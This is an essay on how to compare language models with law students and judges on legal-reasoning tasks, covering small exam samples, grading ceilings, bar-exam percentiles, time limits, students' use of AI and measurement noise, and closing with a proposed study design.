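Eight exams are too few to show whether GPT-5.5 improved. Using all the grades, a standard 95% interval for the difference between the models runs from GPT-5.5 being about one step worse to almost two steps better. This experiment could not reliably detect an improvement of a whole step, such as from an average of A− to an average of A. The earlier improvement from GPT-4-turbo to o3 was much easier to see, because o3's worst grade was only one step below GPT-4-turbo's best.

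The professors acknowledge that the apparent plateau "may reflect noise in our small sample set". ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* reported the plateau without mentioning this caveat.

The grading scale makes improvement even harder to see. For example, if the best student in a class scores 92 out of 100 and the professor gives an A+ for 90 or above, a model that scores 91 gets an A+. A newer model that scores 99 gets the same grade, so the improvement doesn't show, while one that scores 89 gets an A and seems to have declined. Three of o3's eight grades were already at the top, so on exams like those, a newer model could only match o3's grade or get a lower one.

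For the same reason, an A+ can't show how far ahead of the best student a model is. The professors call GPT-5.5's performance "far short of superhuman", which is fair for the exams where it got an A− or a B+. On the two exams where it got an A+, it might have barely matched the best students or far surpassed them.

A better test for a plateau would give the old and new models the same exams and report their raw marks, so that a harder exam or a stronger class could not be mistaken for a change in the model. If both models came close to full marks, professors could compare their answers side by side without knowing which model wrote which. Running each model several times would show how much of the gap was due to chance. OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5.5, so even a real plateau between these two might not have lasted.

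### Two people and thirty questions

LEXam has thousands of exam questions but very little evidence about how people do on them. Institutional restrictions kept Fan and colleagues from using the Zurich students' results, which wouldn't have covered the recombined multiple-choice questions anyway.

In a separate test of people, one bachelor-level student reportedly answered 18 of 30 multiple-choice questions on Swiss law correctly (60%), and one jurist with doctoral-level training answered 24 correctly (80%).

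The jurist scored higher than the student, as expected, but the difference could be luck. By Wilson's method, the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 75% for the student and from about 63% to 91% for the jurist. These intervals overlap, though that doesn't prove the two are equally good. If two people each had a 70% chance of getting any question right, their scores on 30 questions would differ by six or more about one time in eight.

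These intervals account for the choice of questions but not the choice of student, which probably matters more. Another bachelor-level student might have scored 45% or 85%, depending on which courses they had taken and how recently. We can't estimate how much students vary from one student's score, so the 60% describes only that student. It is still a useful rough check that a trained person can answer many of the questions.

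These scores are not directly comparable with the 68.61% that Gemini 2.5 Pro got on LEXam's four-option questions, so the comparison does not show that the model ranks between a student and a jurist. The model answered a different and much larger set, and nobody knows how the student and the jurist would have done on it. Reporting the models' scores on the same 30 questions would help, although the intervals would remain wide.

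Comparing AI systems with students on the written questions would take much more work. No student has taken all the courses the exams come from, so a fair test would need many students, each answering questions from courses they had studied. Someone would also have to check that the model grader was as accurate on students' answers as on AI systems' answers.

### Police stops

In *Prose and Cons*, Abrams and Choi compared models with a law student on a task that looks more like a short exercise. In *Terry v. Ohio*, the US Supreme Court allowed police to stop someone if they have reasonable and articulable suspicion, meaning they can point to specific facts suggesting the person is involved in a crime. After a lawsuit, one large American city agreed to let the plaintiffs' attorneys review its police stops. The attorneys read officers' written accounts of 41,332 randomly chosen stops and decided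 whether each met the standard.

Most of the reports are short. In one, officers stopped a man who was "acting suspiciously" in front of a high school, and the attorneys found no reasonable suspicion. In another, a group of men had blocked the doorway of a food shop for a long time, and the attorneys found that the police had enough reason to stop one of them. As in a rule-based exercise, the reader has a few facts, one vague rule and a yes-or-no question.

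Abrams and Choi trained a law student for the task, with detailed background on the law and several rounds of feedback. They gave GPT-5.2 a prompt based on the same training materials. They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1, training it further on the attorneys' decisions. They measured how often the student and each of the two models agreed with the attorneys on other stops.

The first column of the table gives these results as percentages. The other columns give approximate figures calculated from Abrams and Choi's accuracy and F1 scores, assuming that 80.3% of the stops judged in each row were lawful, as in the full set. The top row shows the results for a program that calls every stop lawful.

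| | All stops | Lawful stops | Unlawful stops | Average of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "lawful" | 80.3 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Law student | 77.0 | 83 | 52 | 68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.5 | 90 | 45 | 68 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 | 90.1 | 95 | 71 | 83 |

In the first column, the student did worse than a program that calls every stop lawful. But that program would be useless for reviewing the police because it never finds an unlawful stop, while the student found about half of them. The last column shows balanced accuracy, the measure *LegalBench* uses, and there the student and GPT-5.2 are about equal. GPT-5.2 scored higher overall mainly because most stops were lawful and it called more of them lawful than the student did.

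The student was also better than GPT-5.2 at judging when to be confident. Abrams and Choi could keep the 41.9% of stops on which the student was most confident and still have 95% agreement with the attorneys. For GPT-5.2, they could keep only 17.0%.

Abrams and Choi write that algorithms can do this analysis far more accurately than law students. The gap is large for the fine-tuned model, though they tested only one student. The evidence for GPT-5.2 is much weaker. The student did especially badly on frisks, which require a reasonable belief that the person is armed and dangerous, agreeing with the attorneys only 52.0% of the time. Another student, or the same one with a more lenient view of what counts as suspicious, could have got quite different results on both tasks.

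The fine-tuned model also learned from far more examples than the student did. Abrams and Choi trained it on 80% of the attorneys' decisions, or about 33,000 stops, while the student got feedback on dozens. Even logistic regression, a simple statistical method that here used only word counts, agreed with the attorneys 83.4% of the time after training on the same decisions, more often than either the student or GPT-5.2. Training on thousands of these attorneys' decisions therefore seems to help a lot, even for a program that can't follow a legal argument.

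Lawyers can reasonably disagree with some of those decisions. An attorney for the city reviewed 1,311 of the same stops and agreed with the plaintiffs' attorneys on 87.0% of them. The fine-tuned model agreed with the plaintiffs' attorneys slightly more often. Their opposing interests in the lawsuit may have made the two sides disagree more than neutral lawyers would. Still, the model may have learned some of the plaintiffs' attorneys' habits as well as the law, and the student may have lost credit for views that the city's attorney shared.

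Some of the stops seem to have been hard for everyone. The two sides' attorneys agreed only 65.4% of the time on the one-eighth of stops where the fine-tuned model was least confident, compared with 95.6% on the one-eighth where it was most confident. A fairer test of a student might leave out the low-confidence stops, or give credit for either answer on them if the student could defend it.

### What about short exercises?

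None of these studies gave students and language models the same workbook exercises on analogies or statutes. The closest comparison comes from the short-answer questions on Minnesota's Employee Benefits exam. ChatGPT beat the class average on a question about a technical part of federal benefits law. On another, about whether a worker could stay on an employer's health plan, it missed the fairly easy point that the employer was too small for the law to apply. Beginning statutory exercises test exactly this kind of check, but the exam also required ChatGPT to remember the law, so it might not have known about the size limit.

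Other studies used suitable questions but didn't focus on law students. The contract questions that Salinas and colleagues used were about as short as workbook exercises, but professors wrote the human answers, so the study doesn't show how first-year students would have done. Some of the questions also asked for explanations of the law rather than asking the respondent to apply it to facts. Nunes and colleagues gave people and models the same short cases about rules, but they didn't set out to test law students, and they compared judgments rather than written analysis.

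The best direct comparison of an AI system with law students may be Aleven and Ashley's 1995 test, which used analogical exercises to compare them with CATO. But CATO worked from factors that people had already identified, so its high marks don't show how well a language model would do if given only the story of a case.

A modern version wouldn't be hard to run. A first-year class could answer some of the odd-numbered exercises in Hill and Vukadin's workbook, which have no sample answers in the book. Each model would get the same pages and answer each exercise several times. Someone would put all the answers into the same format, and at least two teachers would mark them, then guess which ones AI wrote. The guesses would show whether the marking had been blind.

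The number of exercises would matter more than the size of the class. Suppose the gap between the model's mark and the class average has a standard deviation of 15 points out of 100 across exercises. With seven exercises, as in Peoples's study, the 95% interval for the average gap would be about 14 points either way, however many students took part. With forty, it would be about 5 points either way. Forty exercises are a lot for one class to write and for teachers to mark, but several classes could share them, as long as each exercise went to a similar mix of students.

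## Why student scores are a difficult standard

A well-run class experiment would produce a result such as "the model beat 70% of the students". That percentage can change a lot even if the model stays the same, because it also depends on who the students were, how they worked and how teachers marked them.

### The comparison group

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score of 298 out of 400, around the top 10% of candidates. NCBE, which writes the exam, doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI didn't explain where its percentile came from. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the percentile fits a chart from the February 2019 Illinois bar exam, which shows a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

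February candidates are an unusual group, because most of them already failed the exam in July. Martínez therefore compared the same score with three other groups. He used a July chart from Illinois for one, and for the other two he used NCBE's averages and assumed that scores follow a bell curve. The table shows the estimated percentage of each group that GPT-4 outscored.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple-choice | Essays |
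|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who took the exam in July | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| People taking it for the first time | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

(The paper's abstract gives 48 instead of 45 for the whole exam in the last row.)

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. Its percentile falls in the last row because the people who failed are excluded, which leaves a stronger comparison group. If 30 of every 100 first-time candidates fail, for example, excluding them leaves 70 people, and the number GPT-4 outscored falls from 62 to 32. Its percentile therefore drops from 62 to 32/70, or about 46.

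The essay column is the most relevant to law-school exercises because it covers written answers, including the performance test, which supplies its own sources. GPT-4 did about as well on these as a typical July candidate but worse than 85% of the people who passed. Martínez also had doubts about how GPT-4's essays were marked, so the score behind these percentiles is uncertain.

Researchers have to choose some group, but they can publish the raw scores and describe the group well enough for readers to judge whether it suits the readers' purpose. A description of law students would include at least their year, their law school, how the researchers recruited them and how many dropped out. First-year students who volunteer for a paid study in the spring may differ a lot from a whole class that takes a compulsory test in the autumn.

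### Judges, students and the law

A percentile is most useful if the stronger people in the group are also closer to the right answer, but experienced lawyers don't always follow the law more closely than beginners. Spamann and Klöhn gave a war-crimes case to judges and, in a second experiment, to law students. The judges gave less weight to precedent than the students did and were more likely to rule for a sympathetic defendant. When Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave the case to GPT-4o, it decided like the students.

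In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran repeated another experiment, this time with GPT-5. Klerman and Spamann had asked 61 American federal judges to decide which state's law applied to a car crash. A driver had badly injured his friend, and her pain, scarring and similar losses came to $750,000. Nebraska law would let her recover all of it, while Kansas law would cap the award at $250,000.

Some judges had to imagine that they sat in Wyoming, which applies the law of the state where the crash happened. Others sat in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both friends lived at the time. On that view, GPT-5 followed the law in all 200 runs, and the judges followed it 52% of the time. (The judges' figure rises to 61% if each of the experiment's eight versions counts equally,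 as it did for GPT-5.)

This doesn't show that the judges reason badly. They had 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult, and some of them mixed up where the injured woman lived. They seem to have disliked the cap, since the law required it in 46% of their cases and they applied it in 31%. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured person full compensation. The two also doubt that South Dakota law allowed only one correct answer, because the sources in the experiment let a court depart from the law of the shared home state. Some of the judges' "errors" may therefore have been reasonable uses of discretion.

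Posner and Saran ask whether the standard for an AI system should be what judges do or what the formal law requires. Simon (2026) argues in *Can We Trust Humans with Legal Reasoning?* that the main style of American judicial reasoning violates norms of principled legal reasoning, which gives one reason to hesitate before using judges as the standard.

For most law-school exercises, the formal law is the better standard, because students are told to apply the law on the page. A student who ignored a clear cap out of sympathy would lose marks. But a word like "reasonable" leaves room to consider fairness, so the formal law alone isn't enough to determine whether forty minutes was too long to hold Ms Reyes. Exercise writers could decide in advance whether the supplied law settles the outcome. Markers can give credit for the outcome if it does, but should otherwise mark only the reasons.

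### Time, sources and motivation

Many benchmarks have no human scores. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline. Even when researchers test people, they may say little about how they did it. *HumanVQA* (2026) describes an audit of 101 benchmarks for models that handle both images and text. Of these, 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit.

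An experiment at the University of Minnesota in autumn 2025 shows how much such details matter. Law professors Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz gave about a hundred second- and third-year students a three-hour legal assignment. For the first task, the students had 75 minutes to read five sources, twelve pages in all, and write a memo of about 750 words summarising the law.

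A reader commenting on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) objected that the time limit was too short for students to absorb the material. Schwarcz replied that the researchers had set the limit after trying out the task, and that students working without AI had taken 69 minutes on average. He added that the students had a financial incentive to do well.

The 69-minute average is weak evidence that the students had enough time. The limit was 75 minutes, so at least 63% of these students must have worked for more than an hour, and some may have stopped only because time ran out. Schwarcz accepts that some would have done better with more time, but points out that lawyers often work to tight deadlines.

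A shorter time limit would lower students' marks but not a language model's, so the model's lead would widen without any change in its answers. Researchers could measure this effect by randomly giving some students more time. If the extra time raised their marks by ten points, a model's eight-point lead over the other students would be weak evidence that it reasons better than they do.

Access to sources is harder to match. Martínez argues that GPT-4 effectively took a closed-book bar exam "open-book" because it had absorbed so much legal text in training. Students also remember law, but much less of it. On course exams, students have the advantage of knowing what the professor taught, which ChatGPT did not know when it was tested at Minnesota in 2022. Supplying all the law with the exercise reduces both problems.

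An unfamiliar subject also helps. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, the 2025 experiment concerned servitudes on personal property, which are restrictions that stay with an object when its owner sells it. Few students would have known much about this topic beforehand, though a model's training data might still have covered it.

Motivation and tiredness affect only the students. The Minnesota students had a reason to try, but by the last task they had been working for nearly three hours. A study with several exercises should therefore vary their order between students, so that tiredness doesn't make the last exercise seem harder than it is.

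Cowley, Natter and colleagues noted in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (2022) that machine learning researchers had no agreed framework for measuring how well people do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, asks researchers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and what resources they could use. It also asks for any differences between the people's test and the model's. Researchers who test legal reasoning could use the same list.

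### When students use AI

The Minnesota professors wanted to know whether using AI early in a project weakens a student's own reasoning later. They randomly assigned about half the students to use Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first memo, while the others worked without AI. Both groups then went through the same three stages:

1. They answered six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without AI or the sources.
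2. They wrote a second memo applying the law to new facts, in up to 60 minutes and without AI.
3. They revised that memo with Gemini in 20 minutes.

The professors expected the students who had used AI to do worse on the second memo. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that these students' first memos were 50% to 70% better than the other group's, and that their second memos were better too. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz said that the advantage on the second memo disappears after controlling for the quality of the first, and concluded that AI had helped the students understand the law.

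Another explanation is that they had better notes. As Midwest Frontier AI describes the experiment, students could consult their own first memo while writing the second. On the multiple-choice questions, when nobody had a memo, the two groups did about equally well. Six questions are too few to detect a small difference in understanding, but the result is consistent with some of the advantage coming from being able to consult the first memo. Taking that memo away from half of each group would help show which explanation is right.

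A researcher who wants an unaided human baseline should supply all the test materials and allow nothing else. Blocking AI during the test isn't enough, because students could still bring in notes that AI helped them write.

Students who used AI throughout their courses may have learned differently. Schwarcz says nobody has data on these long-term effects, and he still bans AI in his first-year classes. A class tested in 2026 could therefore differ from one tested in 2021 in ways nobody has measured. Researchers should at least ask students how they use AI and report the date of the test.

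At the revision stage, students with weaker memos tended to improve, while some with stronger memos did worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students trusted the AI's changes too much. But some of this pattern would appear even if the revisions made no difference. A very high first mark probably reflects a little luck with the marker, so the second mark will tend to be lower. The opposite happens with very low first marks. Everyone revised with AI, so there was no comparison group to show how large this effect was.

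*AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) reports an experiment comparing students with and without AI. It found that GPT-4 helped students on simple multiple-choice questions but not on complex essay questions, and that the weakest students gained while the best did worse. Schwarcz says that newer systems later helped strong students too.

If AI brings students' marks closer together, it can also change a model's percentile without changing the model's score. Suppose a class averages 70 with a standard deviation of 10. A model that scores 80 beats about 84% of the students. If help from AI cut the standard deviation to 5 and left the average at 70, the same score would beat about 98%.

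Some human baselines explicitly allow participants to use AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a baseline from 424 people who could use the internet and AI tools, as long as they didn't rely exclusively on AI. Such a baseline is useful for some questions, since many people now work this way. But it can't measure how well people reason alone, and a model that matched it would partly be matching other models.

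*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students about whether they notice when AI is wrong. About 79% said they had come across fake citations from AI, 53% said they checked its output only "sometimes", and 71% said they had received no formal training on using AI ethically. The survey relied on self-reports and did not test whether students could find an error.

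Students who had come across several fake citations reported checking more often, averaging 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had come across none. John and colleagues suggest that bad experiences may make students more careful, though they acknowledge that their survey can't establish this. It is at least as plausible that the careful students came across more fakes because they checked more citations. Some of those who reported none may have missed them.

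John and colleagues also tested three AI systems on 60 cases in Indian contract law and asked each system to rate its confidence. Meta AI got 19 cases wrong and rated its confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 every time, so a student couldn't have used the ratings to spot the mistakes. One of Perplexity's answers included an invented seven-day notice period where the statute requires at least 30 days, an error a student could catch in a minute with the statute open.

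Researchers could measure how well students catch AI mistakes by giving them AI answers, some correct and some with planted mistakes, and counting the mistakes they catch and the false alarms. Until someone does this, we can't tell how much an AI-assisted student score reflects the student's own judgment. If students often miss errors, those who secretly use AI could also lower a baseline by submitting answers that contain the model's mistakes.

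### How noise hides a relationship

Suppose researchers want to know whether students who do well on exercises also do well in their first legal jobs. They compare each student's exercise score with a supervisor's rating. Both contain random error, because one exercise may happen to suit a student and one supervisor may be harsher than another. These errors make the relationship look weaker than it is, an effect called attenuation:

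*r*ₒ = *r*ₜ × √(*R*₁ *R*₂)

Here *r*ₒ is the observed correlation, and *r*ₜ is the correlation researchers would observe without random error. *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures. A measure's reliability is the share of its variation that comes from real differences between students.

The formula follows from the definition of a correlation, which is the covariance of two sets of scores (how much they vary together) divided by the product of their standard deviations. If the errors are independent, they don't change the covariance, but they increase both standard deviations. A measure with reliability *R* has a standard deviation 1/√*R* times as large as it would have without error, so the correlation is multiplied by √*R* for each measure.

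If the true correlation is 0.8, the exercises have a reliability of 0.7 and the supervisors' ratings one of 0.6, the researchers should expect to observe

0.8 × √(0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.52.

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. Here, the exercises would seem to account for 27% of the variation in job performance, when the true figure is 64%. Even a perfect relationship would produce a correlation of only about 0.65.

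Researchers can reverse the calculation by dividing 0.52 by 0.65, which gives 0.8, but the result is imprecise in a small study. With 40 students, the 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.52 runs from about 0.25 to 0.72. Dividing both ends by 0.65 gives an interval from 0.38 to 1.1, although no correlation can exceed 1.

Reducing the noise is better. By the same formula that gives the reliability of several markers, quadrupling the number of exercises would raise their reliability from 0.7 to about 0.90. Using two supervisors instead of one would raise the reliability of the ratings from 0.6 to 0.75. With both changes, the expected correlation would be about 0.66.

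Careful marking can be quite reliable. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports a trial of AI tutoring with 131 students in which three people with law doctorates marked the open answers. The reliability of their combined marks was 0.95 before the lessons and 0.96 after. Based on the first figure, a single marker's reliability would have been about 0.86.

These Cronbach's alpha figures don't account for the choice of questions, so a different test could still have ranked the students differently. They also don't show whether one marker is consistently harsher than the others, which would matter if one person marked the students and another marked the model. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) recommends a measure of absolute agreement when two people give marks on a continuous scale and the actual marks matter, not just the ranking.

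Reliability also depends on how much the test-takers differ in ability. Suppose marking errors have a standard deviation of 6 points. In a mixed group whose true abilities have a standard deviation of 15, the reliability is 15² / (15² + 6²), or 0.86. In a selective class whose true abilities have a standard deviation of 5, it is only 0.41, even with the same markers and exercises. A grader that reliably distinguishes strong AI systems from weak ones may therefore rank classmates poorly.

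Noise affects percentiles too. A model that is truly one standard deviation above the average student should beat 84% of a class. But errors spread out the students' marks, so if those marks have a reliability of 0.7 and the model's mark is an average over many runs and exercises, the model will seem to beat only about 80%.

### When equal scores mean different things

Even with perfect marking, a model and a student could get the same score for different reasons. The car crash experiment is an extreme example. GPT-4.1 followed the law 50% of the time, almost the same as the judges' 52%, but it got every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong. Posner and Saran suggest it may simply have favored the law of the friends' home state, whatever the rule required. The judges did better under Wyoming's rule than under South Dakota's vaguer standard. Someone who saw only the totals might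 conclude that GPT-4.1 decides cases much as judges do.

A low score can also hide an ability. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites Firestone's distinction between performance, or how well someone does on a test, and competence, the underlying ability. A student who runs out of time may know how to answer the last exercise. Similarly, a model that must reply with a single number may fail a calculation that it could do by writing out the steps.

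Student scores are hardest to use as a standard when researchers want a test to predict performance on other work. Suppose law schools found that students who score well on an exercise later write better memos. Careful reading might explain both results, since a student who notices in an exercise that a clerk never checked the tape measure will probably also notice an odd date in a client's contract. A model might do well on the exercise because it has seen thousands of similar problems, and then lose track of the date in a 300-page file. In that case, the correlation would hold for students but not for the model.

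Exams for people also tend to leave out what nearly all people can do, because such questions don't separate strong students from weak ones. Bean and colleagues point out, for example, that teachers rarely ask the same question twice in different words. Language models can be sensitive to small changes in wording, so a test for models needs such repeats. Similarly, a model that argues well from *Moss v. Harbor Books* might still invent a second case, which a student who argues equally well is unlikely to do.

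Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with evidence that they measured what they were meant to measure. Comparing models with students provides some of this evidence but can't replace direct checks, such as testing whether students and models miss the same exercises. If each gets 70% right and their mistakes are unrelated, they should both be right or both be wrong on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the exercises. Much more overlap would suggest that the same features make an exercise hard for both, though it wouldn't prove that they solve it the same way.

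To show that exercise scores predict a model's later work, researchers would need to test many models on both the exercises and longer assignments, just as they would with students. Models from the same company are often similar, so ten versions of one model would give much less evidence than ten unrelated models.

### A design for a better comparison

The following design would deal with most of these problems at a cost that several law schools could share.

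Law teachers write 48 new exercises, 16 each for rule-based, analogical and statutory reasoning, and keep them offline until the study is over. Each exercise includes all the law it needs. Before the exercises are used in the study, three other teachers try each one and record whether the law settles the outcome or leaves room for argument.

Four law schools each recruit 20 students near the end of their first year and 20 in their third year, for a total of 160. The researchers report how the students were chosen, their earlier grades, how often they use AI and how many dropped out. They analyse the first-year and third-year students separately.

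Each student answers six exercises, two of each kind, in two supervised sessions on different days. The order varies between students. Students have 30 minutes per exercise, except for a randomly chosen quarter of them, who get 45. They can't use AI, notes or outside sources, and they earn more for better answers. Everyone first sees one practice exercise with a sample answer.

Three models get the same instructions, practice exercise and word limit. Each answers every exercise five times, starting a new conversation each time. This is more like asking one person repeatedly than asking different people, as Posner and Saran acknowledge about their own 200 runs, so the researchers average the five marks for each exercise before comparing a model with students. If the law settles an exercise's outcome, the models also answer a second version in which one changed fact should reverse that outcome.

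The researchers put all the answers to the original exercises into the same format and mix them together. Two teachers independently mark each answer, using a rubric that accepts any outcome the law leaves open. If their marks differ by more than two points out of ten, a third teacher decides. The markers also guess whether a person or a model wrote each answer. For the changed versions of the exercises, someone only needs to check whether the model reached the right outcome.

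On the original exercises, the students would produce 960 answers and the models 720. At ten minutes per answer, marking all 1,680 answers twice would take about 560 hours, or 28 hours for each of twenty teachers. That is a lot of work, but each exercise would have 20 marked student answers, ten from each year.

If the gap between a model and the students again had a standard deviation of 15 points out of 100 across exercises, the 95% interval for the average gap would be about 4 points either way. For each kind of reasoning, it would be about 8 points either way, so the study could detect a large difference in, say, analogical reasoning, but not a small one. Chance variation in which students took part would add a little more uncertainty.

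The researchers could publish half of the exercises with the results and keep the other half private for testing later models. The students' marks on the private half would remain a useful baseline for a few years, but new classes would eventually have to take the test as law school teaching and students' use of AI changed.
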